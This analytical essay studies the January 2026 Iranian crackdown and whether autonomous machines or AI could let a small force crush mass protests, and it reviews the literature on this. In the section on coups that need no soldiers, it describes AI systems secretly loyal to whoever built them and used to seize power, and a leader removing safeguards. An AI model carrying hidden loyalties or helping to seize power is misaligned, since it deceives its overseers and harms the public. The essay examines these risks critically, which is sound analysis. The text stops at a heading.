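Estimates of the death toll differ by more than a factor of ten. HRANA, Iran Human Rights and Iran International published figures, and Reuters, CBS News and *Time* reported others from unnamed officials, activists and hospital records.

| Deaths | Who gave the figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 3,117 | Iranian government, 21 January | Official count, including security forces and 690 people it called rioters |
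| At least 3,379 protesters | Iran Human Rights, mid-January | Health ministry sources, for 15 of the 31 provinces |
| At least 5,000 | An unnamed Iranian official, to Reuters, 18 January | Deaths the official said the authorities had verified, including about 500 security personnel |
| 5,000 to 20,000 | Mai Sato, UN special rapporteur on Iran, 16 January | A minimum, and an upper figure from medical sources |
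| Over 7,000 | HRANA, 12 February | Deaths verified case by case, with about 12,000 more under review |
| 12,000 to 20,000 | Activist groups, through a source who spoke to CBS News, 13 January | Reports from medical officials |
| Up to 30,000 | *Time* | Hospital records |
| Over 36,000 | Iran International | Internal security briefings that the channel says it obtained |

HRANA's figure is the most reliable minimum, because the agency has checked each death it counts. The true number is almost certainly higher, since the shutdown and threats against families made checking difficult. The highest figures depend on documents that outsiders have been unable to examine. Iran International's estimate also tripled, from at least 12,000 in mid-January, and the outlet attributed both figures to sources inside the state.

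Reports from Isfahan province show how hard the larger numbers are to confirm. A medical worker told Iran Human Rights that more than 5,000 people had died in two cities, Isfahan and Shahin Shahr, and that five hospitals had recorded over 2,000 deaths. But the worker's figures for five named hospitals add up to between 750 and 1,070. Two other sources said the provincial forensic office had registered at least 1,600 deaths. Killing even the lowest of these numbers of people would be a massacre, and if 1,600 is right, the deaths in this one province equal half the official national toll.

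Iran's death toll is too uncertain to be used to locate a threshold. The official toll is one death for every 30,000 Iranians, about the same as Bahrain's rate in 2011. HRANA's count is one for every 13,000, close to the rate in Libya, where shooting led to war. Iran International's figure would be one for every 2,600, a higher rate than in the first nine months of Syria's uprising. By any of these counts, Iran's government killed a larger share of its people than the governments of Myanmar (by mid-April 2021), Bangladesh or Nepal, and it did most of the killing in two days. That is consistent with a threshold effect, but there are too few cases to establish one.

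### Which forces did the killing

The police acted first. *What Member States Need to Know Ahead of the Special Session*, a briefing by HRANA's parent organisation, HRA, says the government then deployed ground forces of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps across the country. The Guards are a second army, founded after the 1979 revolution to protect the new regime, and they own large parts of the economy. The Basij, a volunteer militia under their command, has branches in neighbourhoods, workplaces and universities. Iran International's sources said the Guards and the Basij did most of the shooting. The commander of the police special forces denied that police had used firearms, but Amnesty International lists police units among those involved in the deadly crackdown.

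No reliable source reports how many people the government deployed. CIVICUS Lens puts the strength of the Guards at 190,000, or two for every thousand Iranians, but that figure covers the whole organisation, including its navy and missile forces. Estimates of how many Basij members the state can call up range from about 100,000 to a million. Together, the Guards and the Basij would number about 3 to 13 for every thousand Iranians, not counting the police or the regular army.

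Press reports in January said Iraqi Shia militiamen had crossed the border to help, with estimates from several hundred to several thousand. These reports are plausible, since Iran had armed and paid such groups for years, but Amnesty International's list of the forces involved does not include them. Even 5,000 foreign fighters would have equalled less than 3% of the Guards' manpower. Because they had no relatives in the crowd, they could have been useful if Iranian forces had refused to fire on protesters, but Iran's rulers do not appear to have needed them for that.

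Activists reported that individual soldiers were punished for refusing to fire. Nobody outside Iran knows how many refused. CIVICUS Lens found no significant defections among the elite and no sign of a split in the security forces. The government relied on organisations whose members had a lot to lose if it fell, as Syria's government did in 1982.

### A small force or a large apparatus?

The best argument for calling this force small is its size relative to the population. Even 13 per thousand inhabitants is fewer than in Beijing (about 20), in the retaking of Gwangju (27) or at Hama (60). Those governments concentrated their troops on one city, whereas Iran's faced protests in about 200 at once. If all 190,000 Guards had been on the streets, there would have been an average of fewer than 1,000 per city. In some places a handful of armed men apparently dispersed a gathering. In Khomeini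 Shahr, for example, the witness said the agents arrived in two cars and on a motorcycle.

But those agents were attacking people who had seen their neighbours shot on two previous days and knew that far more armed men were nearby. A few gunmen also could not have done all the work that followed the killings. A person living near Tehran described checkpoints "in every block", where security forces searched cars and phones. Patrols enforced the curfews in major cities. According to CIVICUS Lens, the authorities used facial recognition to identify protesters and then raided their homes. Other personnel guarded hospitals, questioned the wounded, supervised funerals and processed tens of thousands of prisoners.

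The crackdown in Iran is therefore best described as the unrestrained use of a large standing apparatus. In the eleven days before 8 January, the state killed dozens of people but failed to stop the protests. On 8 January it killed more people and also sent the Guards' ground forces onto the streets alongside the police. Because both changes happened at once, as at Andijan, nobody can measure their effects separately.

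Iran does weaken one argument against the small-force claim. It suggests that clearing the streets of a large country may take far fewer than the 20 to 60 personnel per thousand inhabitants that governments used in Beijing, Gwangju and Hama. Assad had three or four dependable soldiers per thousand in Syria and could not hold the country, but by then his opponents had guns. Most Iranian protesters had none, and the government broke up the protests before many of them could get any.

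### What emptied the streets in January

The recorded number of protests fell quickly. The American groups listed 116 in their update of 9 January, 60 on 10 January, 22 on 11 January, 14 on 12 January and 7 on 13 January. From then until 28 January they recorded only one more, in the south-eastern city of Zahedan.

In the movements that Cantoni and colleagues studied, the number of cities with protests was still about 40% of its maximum five days after the peak. In Iran the number of protests on 13 January, five days after the peak, was 6% of the figure in the update of 9 January. Some of the difference must come from the shutdown, which stopped people from sending out videos. People who crossed into Iraq told the BBC that demonstrations had continued into that week, and in some neighbourhoods residents still chanted from their windows. But Iranians who managed to call abroad described quiet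 cities. The protests clearly ended much faster than they would have by fading on their own.

The killings are the most likely main cause, because the alternatives fit the dates less well:

- **The shutdown** began on 8 January, but large crowds still came out on the following night. Bangladesh also cut off the internet in 2024, and Hasina still fell. Nepal's narrower ban on social media helped to start the protests there.
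- **The mass arrests** mostly came later. HRANA had counted about 2,000 arrests by 6 January, compared with 42,324 by 27 January.
- **Concessions** were tiny, and the government had offered them before the crowds reached their peak.

The shutdown probably made the killings more effective. People deciding whether to go out on 10 January could not find out whether anyone else was going, and in Granovetter's model, whether a crowd forms depends on how many others people expect to join. The shutdown also kept most images of the dead from reaching Iranians and foreigners who might have been outraged. This matters if, as research on censorship and backfire suggests, people have to hear about a killing before it can turn them against the government.

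Hiding a massacre also makes it less frightening, so the Iranian government controlled the news instead of suppressing all of it. State television showed makeshift mortuaries and blamed "terrorists" for the deaths, and the authorities sent daily text messages warning people not to help the country's enemies. Families had seen the bodies, but officials often forced them to bury their dead at night or to say that the victims had belonged to the Basij. These restrictions made it harder for funerals to turn into new protests, as funerals had in 1978.

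### Arrests and executions

The arrests explain more of the quiet in the following weeks. The Human Rights Council's mission cites an estimate of over 50,000 arrests by mid-February. The judiciary said it had referred 10,538 people for prosecution and issued more than 8,800 indictments. Those detained included lawyers, doctors who had treated the wounded, and people who had only posted messages of support. This was partly selective violence, but staying out of politics did not guarantee safety. A courier who had stopped to help two injured women was among 14 people sentenced to death in mid-February.

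Executions continued after public attention moved to the war. A UN count quoted by Chaharmahaliyan in August lists at least 56 people executed on national security charges since 19 March, 27 of whom had taken part in the January protests. In September the UN mission concluded that the state had committed crimes against humanity. It reported at least 29 protest-related executions, five of them in public, and said that more than 70 other people were at risk of execution, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). It also found that security forces had killed at least 221 children.

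The crackdown of January 2026 was far deadlier than the two before it. HRANA's count of the dead is about 13 times the number who died in the protests of 2022 and 2023, and more than four times Reuters' figure for November 2019. CIVICUS Lens argues that the use of the Guards' ground forces, normally kept for insurgencies, shows that the government finds each uprising harder to control. This is reasonable, but the government may also have concluded from 2022 that killing people gradually lets a protest go on for months.

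### February, the war and the rest of 2026

Protest returned within six weeks. Mourners chanted against the government at ceremonies around 17 February, forty days after the worst killings. When the new university term began on 21 February, students in Tehran and other cities demonstrated for several days and fought with members of the Basij. The crowds were much smaller than in January, but people were again protesting openly even though they knew what the government was prepared to do.

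On 28 February Israel and the United States began bombing Iran. They killed Khamenei and other senior officials, and the government shut down the internet again. Nobody can know whether the student protests would have grown or died out. Bombing gives people a reason to stay indoors unrelated to what happened in January. It may also have led some opponents of the government to support their country against a foreign attack, and it gave officials an excuse to treat protesters as enemy agents. But the death of Khamenei and the weakening of the state might have encouraged a revolt in other circumstances.

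The January killings can therefore explain most of the dispersal and, together with the patrols and arrests, about six weeks with almost no protest. The war affected everything after 28 February, so later events are very weak evidence of how far the killings demobilised protesters. The regime has survived the loss of its leader, but the Guards' loyalty during the war probably mattered at least as much to its survival as anything they did to protesters in January.

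By December 2026 Iranians were protesting regularly about money, though not in large national marches. On 6 December steelworkers, pensioners and retired teachers demonstrated in Tehran, Isfahan, Ahvaz and Shush, according to Galestan (2026), in *Iran’s Medicine Prices Surge as Pensioners Protest and Authorities Tighten Financial Restrictions*, published by an exiled opposition group. Counts of such protests are unreliable. Hakam (2026), in *Iran Records at Least 48 Protest Actions in October 2026*, counted at least 48 that month and found that pensioners led the largest share. A few weeks earlier the same opposition-aligned outlet had published Hamidi (2026), *Iran*, which counted 201 in one month. The gap is so wide that the two writers may have been counting different things. CIVICUS Lens counts at least 471 labour protests in the second half of 2025, or about 78 a month, which falls between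 the two later figures. Economic protest may thus have returned to roughly its level before the uprising, with inflation now close to 90%.

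## The argument applied to machines, 2012 to 2026

Most writers who fear armed machines argue that the machines would obey orders. Few argue that a small number would be enough to break a mass protest, and none of the best-known works compares its claim with how many troops governments have needed in the past. By December 2026 governments had used drones to drop tear gas on crowds and to kill civilians, but there was no confirmed case of a government using an autonomous weapon (one that selects and attacks targets without a human decision) against a protest.

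### From soldiers who refuse to cheap robot armies

In a November 2012 article for Human Rights Watch, Tom Malinowski gave the loyalty argument its usual form. He assumed that empathy, revulsion, loyalty to their community or fear of punishment limits what most soldiers will do, and that machines would have no such limits. He imagined Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, with autonomous drones that hunted protest leaders or fired on any gathering of more than five people.

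Malinowski did not say how many drones this would take. Assad is also an awkward example, because his forces had already been shooting protesters for twenty months when the article appeared, and this had led to a civil war.

The economist Noah Smith (2014) added a claim about cost in *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power*. He reasoned that guns are cheap and almost anyone can learn to use one, so for centuries military power went to whoever could motivate large numbers of people. Even Stalin and Mao had to win many people over. Smith argued that if autonomous drones became cheaper than infantry at any scale, their owners could ignore public opinion. In the version published by Quartz, *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, he wrote that "the few will be able to do whatever they want to the many".

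Smith's "few" are the owners of the robots. His argument applies equally to a ruler with a million cheap drones and a ruler with a thousand, so it doesn't support the idea that a small force is enough. His historical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Infantry with pikes, bows and guns had ended the dominance of mounted knights by about 1500, some three centuries before mass democracy. Hariri and Wingender found that modern arms help autocrats, which suggests that later firearms, such as machine guns, worked against popular power.

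Smith argued in 2025, in Noahpinion's *The future of war is the future of society*, that the war in Ukraine had vindicated the forecast. Drones dominated the battlefield there, but people still piloted them, and the supply of skilled pilots limited how many could fly at once. Smith did not revisit the claim about popular uprisings. Ukraine is weak evidence for that claim because both sides used drones against an opposing army and alongside hundreds of thousands of their own soldiers.

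### A smaller circle of loyal people

In a 2016 essay for Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, Heather Roff applied the argument to how dictators stay in power. Roff started from the work of Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who hold that a leader survives by satisfying a "winning coalition", the supporters without whom the leader would fall. This coalition may be millions of voters in a democracy, but in a dictatorship it may be a few hundred generals, police chiefs and party bosses, who expect money or status in return for their support.

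Roff argued that automated surveillance and violence would make many of these people unnecessary. Machines don't need wages, and the ruler could frighten the remaining members of the coalition instead of paying them. Roff considered the objections that rulers need large bureaucracies and that terror rarely works for long. Roff replied that every past system of oppression relied on people, who take bribes, grow jealous and change their minds, so history is a poor guide to a system that does not rely on them. This is a fair point, but it makes the claim very hard to check.

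The ruler would also have to satisfy the engineers who maintain the machines, and a skilled engineer is harder to replace than a policeman.

The clearest early claim about the size of the force came from a reader's comment under Roff's essay. The commenter argued that even without full autonomy, riot-control robots might reduce the number of loyalists a government needs, because it might need fewer remote operators and could supervise them more closely. The robots might also use less violence than police, because an operator at a safe distance has no need to shoot in self-defence. The commenter's main argument for machines was that they could break up a crowd without creating martyrs.

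The comment is plausible but includes no figures. Each refusal would also matter more with fewer operators, since a few dozen people walking out might ground much of the force.

### The price of controlling a population

Erik Gartzke, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, set out the economics more fully in *Blood and robots* (2019). He treats security as something governments produce from labour and machinery, much as factories produce goods. Armies have long replaced soldiers with tanks and aircraft, but controlling a population still takes many people, because bombers and submarines are little use against a crowd. Gartzke thinks the cost of that labour helped end European colonialism.

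Cheap ground robots could take over patrols and other routine work, which might make occupation affordable again. Gartzke argues that whatever makes it cheaper to control people abroad also makes it cheaper to repress people at home. Democracy spread partly because governing by consent cost less than coercion, and automation could reverse that, though Gartzke calls this last step highly speculative.

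The argument concerns the price of each patrol, so a government might respond by buying more robots than it ever had soldiers.

Gartzke's account of war also gives a reason for doubt. It distinguishes conquest, or taking something directly, from coercion, or threatening people until they do what you want. Only coercion depends on the victim giving in. Saddam Hussein, for example, kept his army in Kuwait through weeks of one-sided bombing in 1991. Clearing a square is closer to conquest, but getting strikers back to work is coercion, so machines that are good at clearing squares may do little about strikes.

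Gartzke also expects people who face machines to look for human targets elsewhere, because destroying a robot does its owner little harm. An opposition that could neither win over nor hurt robot police might attack officials instead. This backfire would differ from the mass protests that followed earlier shootings, and it might be more violent.

### Coups that need no soldiers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about seizing power rather than suppressing protest. It assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Such systems might be openly loyal to one leader or secretly loyal to whoever built them. A small group might also keep the most capable systems to itself.

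The report argues that a coup would not require a fully automated military, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. In an interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that 10% of the systems would be enough if they were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing during the crisis.

Davidson bases this on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, so each tries to be on the winning side. Plotters who seize the radio station and announce that they have won can succeed even if most of the army dislikes them, because no unit knows that the others dislike them too.

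This reasoning does not transfer easily to crowds. A tenth of an army can win a coup because the other nine-tenths stay in barracks, whereas protesters are already on the streets and somebody has to make them leave. Davidson says that a president with a robot army could order drones to clear a protest, probably without shooting everyone, but does not say how many drones it would take. In one of the report's invented scenarios, thousands of small drones patrol a capital, but that number is not an estimate.

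Forethought also gives a reason to doubt that machines would be perfectly reliable. If one developer's AI designed most of a country's military systems, those systems might share the same flaws, and an intruder could disable or take over many of them at once. This might happen faster than the soldiers' defection in Petrograd in 1917, when it took most of a day for 60,000 of them to join the revolt.

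| Work | Claim about loyalty | Claim about numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch, 2012 | Machines would carry out orders that soldiers refuse | None |
| Smith, 2014 | The owners of robot armies could ignore public opinion | None; the claim is that robots will cost less than infantry |
| Duck of Minerva, 2016 | A ruler would not have to reward the people who do the repressing | None from Roff; a commenter expects fewer operators and loyalists |
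| Gartzke, 2019 | Machines could replace reliable human occupiers | None; the claim is that occupation and repression will cost less |
| Forethought, 2025 | AI could obey one person, openly or secretly | A small part of the military can carry out a coup; no figure for crowds |

The loyalty of machines would by itself allow a smaller force only if the human force included soldiers whom the ruler could not use or had deployed in case others refused orders. The reduction would be large in Syria, where perhaps two-thirds of the army was undependable, but might be very small in Andijan, where no unit is known to have refused.

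### Can machines hold a country?

Critics of these arguments reply that occupation is harder than battle. A protest movement can force a government to hold its own cities as if they were foreign territory, and governments have done this successfully in the past with a dense presence of riflemen and police. Robots may shoot as well as soldiers, but they are no better at persuading people to accept a government. Without some acceptance, the critics say, a state gets little out of a modern economy. Even a government that knew exactly who its opponents were would gain nothing by killing the people whose work it needs.

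The claim about manpower fits the historical cases well. In Beijing, Andijan and Iran, keeping order after the shooting took large numbers of people. But the claim does not rebut Gartzke's argument that robots could do the patrolling. Much of the other work is reading messages, checking identities and sorting files, and software can already do a good deal of it. People still have to question prisoners, run the courts and watch over funerals. The manpower needed for an occupation could therefore fall gradually, well before anyone could automate all the work.

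The claim about the economy is harder to answer, and it resembles Arendt's view that terror ends by paralysing the country. The usual reply is that automated production would remove the need for cooperation. Smith compares a state that gets everything it needs from robots to one that lives on oil, whose rulers depend less on their people's work. Davidson cites Ghana, where a military government eventually handed back power because so much of society would not cooperate. He argues that sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people who refused. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run, which might fall below $1 once factories make them in large numbers.

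The critics answer that robots would still have to protect the mines, pipelines and factories. They think no practical number could do so against a truly hostile population unless the government was prepared to kill or expel everyone nearby. This probably goes too far, since governments have used human soldiers to guard oilfields in hostile regions for decades. But the critics are right that sabotage would remain cheap.

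The outcome depends on how much of the economy still needs people. In December 2026 no country could run its farms, ports and power stations without them, so the full version of the reply describes a possible future. A partial version is closer to present conditions. Some Gulf states already depend largely on foreign workers, whom they can deport, and a government that automated its main source of income would have less to fear from a strike in that industry.

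In *Democracy and Robots*, a set of slides from 2018, Gartzke treats knowledge work as an exception because it "cannot be coerced", so rulers have to offer rewards instead. This protection was stronger in 2018 than it is now, because AI does a growing share of such work.

A government's need for its people's cooperation does little to stop it from dispersing a protest, since it can clear a square without ruining its economy. That need is a much more serious obstacle to ruling for years over a population that refuses to work.

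### Would machines kill more selectively?

Some writers expect machines to make repression more precise. Roff described weapons linked to systems that track people's movements, faces and social media. A government with such weapons might kill a few organisers and frighten everyone else, instead of firing into a crowd. It might then need less violence, since Zhukov's work suggests that a state with better information reaches the threshold sooner.

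This claim confuses identifying a person with knowing what that person has done. Software can match a face in a crowd to an identity photograph, but the match does not show whether the person organised the march, came to film it or was looking for a missing son.

American intelligence documents published in 2015 describe a program that searched Pakistani telephone records for al-Qaeda couriers. It gave a very high score to Ahmad Zaidan, the head of Al Jazeera's office in Islamabad. Zaidan did travel to meet militants, but he went to interview them as a journalist, not to carry messages.

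Israel's use of a system called Lavender in Gaza suggests how often automated targeting might misidentify people. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that a sample check had found about 10% of the labels wrong. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said the system was a database for analysts.

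Even a very accurate system would make many mistakes if the people it was looking for were rare. Suppose that a city has one million adults, of whom 1,000 are organisers. A system correctly flags 99% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. The share of flagged people who really are organisers is

(0.99 × 1,000) / (0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 999,000) = 990 / 10,980

or about 9%. More than nine out of ten of the people flagged would be innocent of organising anything. For nine out of ten to be organisers, the system could wrongly flag only about one person in 9,000.

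Some movements may have no leaders to find. Many recent protests, including Iran's in 2022, had little central organisation. In Granovetter's imaginary crowd, replacing one person stopped the riot, but that person was not a leader, and an outside observer could not have told why they mattered.

Mistakes would weaken deterrence if people noticed them, because staying at home would no longer seem safe. Mistakes also produce the victims most likely to cause outrage, such as the deaf bystander whom the paratroopers killed in Gwangju.

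But the public may not know who was innocent. If people believe the system is accurate, they may assume each victim was guilty, especially when the government controls the news. People might also avoid anyone they suspected of activism, for fear that the system would flag them too. Wrongful killings could then isolate the organisers instead of bringing them allies. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how many people know the victims personally.

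If the machines were perfectly accurate and killed only organisers, ordinary marchers would have less to fear than they do from soldiers firing into a crowd. The government would then be relying on the movement to collapse without its organisers, which might not happen if the movement had few leaders.

Better aim also does not determine whom a government chooses to kill. Gartzke points out that Britain and the United States entered the Second World War planning to bomb military targets accurately, but by its end were killing civilians in huge numbers because accurate bombing had not worked. Gartzke expects automation to make attacks on civilians more likely.

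### What governments have used drones for

Police and soldiers have so far used machines against crowds mainly to deliver tear gas and similar weapons.

- **Gaza, 2018.** Israeli forces dropped tear gas from drones on Palestinians demonstrating at the boundary fence. Human snipers did most of the killing. The demonstrations continued until the end of 2019, although more than 200 people had died.
- **The West Bank, 2022.** The Associated Press reported that Israel had installed remotely controlled guns in Hebron and above a refugee camp. They fired tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Software tracked the targets, but soldiers chose them and decided when to fire.
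- **India, 2024.** Police in the state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones on farmers marching towards Delhi. Thousands of police and rows of concrete barriers also blocked the road. The farmers stopped there and camped for 13 months, until police evicted them.

In Gaza and India, the drones were a small addition to a large human force. They may have helped keep people back, but they did not end either protest.

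Armed drones have killed many civilians, mostly in wars. In December 2023 a Nigerian army drone killed at least 85 villagers at a religious celebration. The army said it had mistaken them for bandits. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in 2025 that Russian drone operators had deliberately attacked civilians in and around the Ukrainian city of Kherson, and that the killings were crimes against humanity. It also found that the attacks spread terror and led thousands of people to leave.

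Kherson is the best evidence that small armed drones can frighten people off the streets. But the city was also under artillery fire, and the commission thought the attackers wanted the inhabitants to leave. A ruler facing protests usually wants people to stop marching and go back to work, so driving them out of the city would be a poor result.

Haiti is a closer test of the occupation objection. From March 2025 a government task force used explosive drones against the gangs that controlled most of the capital, Port-au-Prince. The drones killed hundreds of people, including at least eight children in one September attack aimed at a gang leader. At the end of the year the gangs still held most of the city. The gangs were armed, unlike most protesters, and the police were too few to move in after the strikes and hold the neighbourhoods.

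The deadliest recent air attack on a political gathering used a crewed aircraft, not a drone. In October 2025, a Myanmar army motorized paraglider bombed a candlelit protest in the Sagaing region, killing at least 24 people.

People controlled the weapons in all of these cases, as far as anyone has established. The best-known possible use of an autonomous weapon was in Libya in 2020, against retreating soldiers rather than protesters. UN experts reported that drones able to attack without an operator had pursued the soldiers, but did not establish whether the drones had selected their own targets.

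The lack of a confirmed case involving a protest is fairly good evidence that such use has not become common, but it cannot rule out a single hidden case. A witness on the ground cannot tell whether a person or a program is controlling a drone, and a government that shuts down communications, as Iran did in January 2026, can keep most of the evidence from getting out.

### Talks on autonomous weapons and rules for policing

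In 2012, Malinowski called for a treaty banning offensive weapons that kill without human intervention. Governments have discussed the subject since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

The latest conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. More than 100 states had wanted new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries had led the push to negotiate a treaty within a year. The parties agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might carry no legal obligations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)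 attributes the weaker wording to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that the talks will continue until 2028.

Even a binding agreement under this convention that strictly limited autonomous weapons would not prohibit a government from using them on a demonstration. The convention applies to armed conflict, and a 2001 amendment that extended it to civil wars expressly excludes riots and similar disturbances.

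The UN General Assembly can act without consensus, and 166 states voted in December 2024 for further consultations there. A treaty negotiated through the Assembly could in principle cover policing, but it would not bind states that refused to join.

UN principles adopted in 1990 allow police to kill intentionally only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life. In 2020 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, stated that police must never use fully autonomous weapons against an assembly if the weapons can apply lethal force without meaningful human intervention.

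Courts give weight to the committee's interpretation, but no one can enforce it against a government determined to ignore it. China has signed the treaty but not ratified it, and Myanmar has done neither. Iran is a party, but that did not prevent the killings of January 2026.

Forethought tentatively proposes requiring developers to build autonomous weapons that cannot fire on a country's own citizens, leaving only human soldiers to deal with an uprising. It also suggests dividing control of such weapons among many officers. Both measures would preserve the possibility that someone refuses. But a ruler would have to accept them before a crisis began, and Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many such safeguards on the way to seizing power.

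## How many machines the historical record implies

The historical record does not show how many machines a ruler would need, because no government is known to have broken a mass protest with machines and few have published how many people they used. Past deployments can still be divided into parts to see which ones automation would remove. Obedient machines would remove the need for troops held in reserve in case others refuse orders. They would not by themselves reduce the number of places a government has to control once the crowd has gone, and controlling those places occupied most of the troops at Amritsar and Gwangju.

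### A simple accounting

Write the total force, F, as

F = max(C, H) / r + S

- C is the force it takes to clear the crowd (dispersal).
- H is the holding force.
- r is the share of the armed force who obey.
- S is the support staff, such as mechanics, drivers, signallers and clerks.

The formula uses the larger of C and H, not their sum, because the people who clear a square can usually stay to guard it. Dividing by r adds the extra soldiers needed because some will refuse. If only half will obey, a government that needs 1,000 willing soldiers has to send 2,000.

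Every figure in the following example is invented. Suppose that clearing the crowds takes 10,000 people, holding the country takes 60,000, half the soldiers obey and there are 20,000 support staff. Then

F = 60,000 / 0.5 + 20,000 = 140,000

If machines that never refuse orders replace the soldiers, r rises to 1 and F falls to 80,000. This reduction, which quantifies the loyalty argument, is large, but the government still needs the equivalent of an army. If the machines are also so good at clearing crowds that C falls from 10,000 to 1,000, F stays at 80,000, because H, which sets the total, is still 60,000.

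Suppose instead that C stays at 10,000, but a massacre frightens people so badly that 5,000 machines can hold the country. C is now larger than that 5,000, so F falls to 30,000.

| | Half obey | All obey |
|---|---|---|
| Holding takes 60,000 | 140,000 | 80,000 |
| Holding takes 5,000 | 40,000 | 30,000 |

In this example, fear without obedience reduces the force needed by 100,000 people, and obedience without fear reduces it by 60,000. Adding obedience to that level of fear reduces it by only another 10,000. More generally, if fear brings H below C, it reduces the force more than full obedience would whenever C is smaller than r × H. Obedience matters more only if the army is close to mutiny or if clearing the crowd takes nearly as many people as holding the country. The dispute about small forces is therefore mainly about whether fear can replace presence.

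The formula's biggest simplification is treating r as a fixed number that the ruler knows. In Petrograd in 1917, r collapsed within a day, and no reserve would have been large enough. Rulers have to guess r in advance, so a huge deployment may only reflect their worry and does not show that they needed a force that large.

### Beijing, Andijan and Iran

| | Beijing, 1989 | Andijan, 2005 | Iran, January 2026 |
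|---|---|---|---|
| Total force (F) | About 200,000 | Unknown; 20,000 by one second-hand account | Unknown |
| Dispersal (C) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Holding (H) | Unknown; martial law lasted over seven months | Unknown; checkpoints, patrols and mass questioning | Unknown; checkpoints and patrols for weeks |
| Share who obeyed (r) | Unknown; several units stood aside | Unknown; no known refusals | Unknown; no known large defections |
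| Support staff (S) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Only one of the fifteen entries is a usable number, and it leaves people out, because Wu told Cao that he had counted only the units that entered Beijing. The 38th Group Army had about 70,000 personnel, but its original orders were to send 15,000. Some of those who stayed behind must have been supplying the troops who went, and those suppliers belong in S.

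Predicting the size of a machine force from these cases therefore means guessing most of the terms. The cases are more useful as evidence about fear and presence, because we can see what each government did after the shooting.

Deseret News' *Chinese Lift Martial Law in Beijing* called the end of martial law largely cosmetic because strict laws against dissent remained. *Time* reported that soldiers in police uniforms were appearing all over the city, so the official dates of martial law understate how long the force holding Beijing stayed.

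Much of the Andijan column is unknown partly because President Karimov blocked outside investigations, as Garrels reported in *Report Accuses Uzbek Government of a 'Massacre'* (2005). Even if C was small there, the government went on to use many other people, as interrogators and jailers took over from soldiers in holding the city. Rights groups were still describing the detentions and forced confessions four months later, according to IPS's *Andijan Killings Set Off Massive Crackdown* (2005).

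Iran's patrols also stayed on the streets for weeks after the crowds had gone. In February, Human Rights Watch was still reporting a heavy military presence in many cities. On 27 January, Critical Threats and ISW (2026), the two American research groups that had counted the protests, judged that the continuing crackdown was worsening the economic collapse that had caused the unrest. A government that trusted fear to keep people at home would have had good reason to withdraw its patrols.

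That suggests, but does not prove, that fear cannot replace forces on the streets, because a nervous government may deploy more of them than it needs. Governments that killed protesters and then withdrew provide a better test. Bahrain's did so in February 2011 and Syria's did so in Hama that June, and both times the crowds came back larger. But the shootings had killed four people in Bahrain and dozens in Hama, so someone who believes in a threshold effect could say that neither government had frightened people enough. No government in these cases killed thousands of unarmed protesters and then withdrew its police from the streets.

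### Why the holding force grows

When protests break out in many cities at once, a government cannot move the same troops from one to the next. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of ten cities takes 3,000 people to hold. The same 3,000 can deal with all ten if the cities rise one at a time and each stays quiet afterwards, but the government needs 30,000 if they rise together. Inshorts' *ISW records 116 protests across Iran despite blackout* summarises a warning from the Institute for the Study of War that the scale of the unrest might be straining local security forces. Recorded protests almost stopped within days, so any such strain did not keep the uprising going. The number of cities raises H only while people in those cities keep protesting.

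Armed resistance raises H for longer, as it did for Assad in Syria. Two policemen can watch a street full of frightened people, but not if someone may shoot at them. S also grows, because supplies need an escort. Machines would face the same difficulties, since people can destroy them or steal their fuel.

The formula fits strikes badly. Guards can stop strikers from damaging a refinery but cannot run it, so beyond some point increasing H achieves nothing. Replacing the strikers would increase S instead.

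The methods used to hold a country can also damage its economy, even without a strike. During Iran's internet shutdown, holders of commercial cards got about twenty minutes of supervised internet access a day at chambers of commerce, according to a HRANA report quoted in the Home Office's bulletin. Lost trade hurts the shopkeepers who started the protests, and if it impoverishes them, the government may have to hold the same streets against new protests.

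### How information can shrink it

Surveillance and arrests may lower H because they let a government deal with protesters later and one at a time. Police who can identify marchers from recordings, as Iran's did, do not have to stop them on the day. Human Rights Watch cites a statement by the Revolutionary Guards' intelligence organisation that at least 11,000 people had received summonses by 26 January. A summons takes far less work than a raid if people are frightened enough to turn up.

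Records from one protest also help a government suppress the next. An activist quoted by The Jerusalem Post said Iranian security forces were detaining people they had arrested in earlier years, even those who had stayed home this time, along with their relatives. China's leader, Xi Jinping, seems to prefer to act even earlier. Torigian thinks Xi cares so much about extending the party's control at the grassroots because he never wants to face another 1989.

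But arrests also require people. Ynet's *Iran's crackdown continues* retells an Associated Press report that agents in about half a dozen cars came at two in the morning for two sisters who had joined the January protests a week earlier. If each of the 42,486 arrests in HRANA's count took ten working days (an invented figure) for the raid, questioning, guarding and paperwork, the total would be about 425,000 working days, or more than 14,000 people working every day for a month. Arrests can reduce the number of people needed on patrol while increasing the number needed in offices and prisons.

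Automation might therefore replace more people in offices than on the streets. Forethought notes that governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully, and that cheap AI labour would remove this limit. Software that reads messages, matches faces and drafts indictments would lower H without adding any armed machines.

### What a count of machines leaves out

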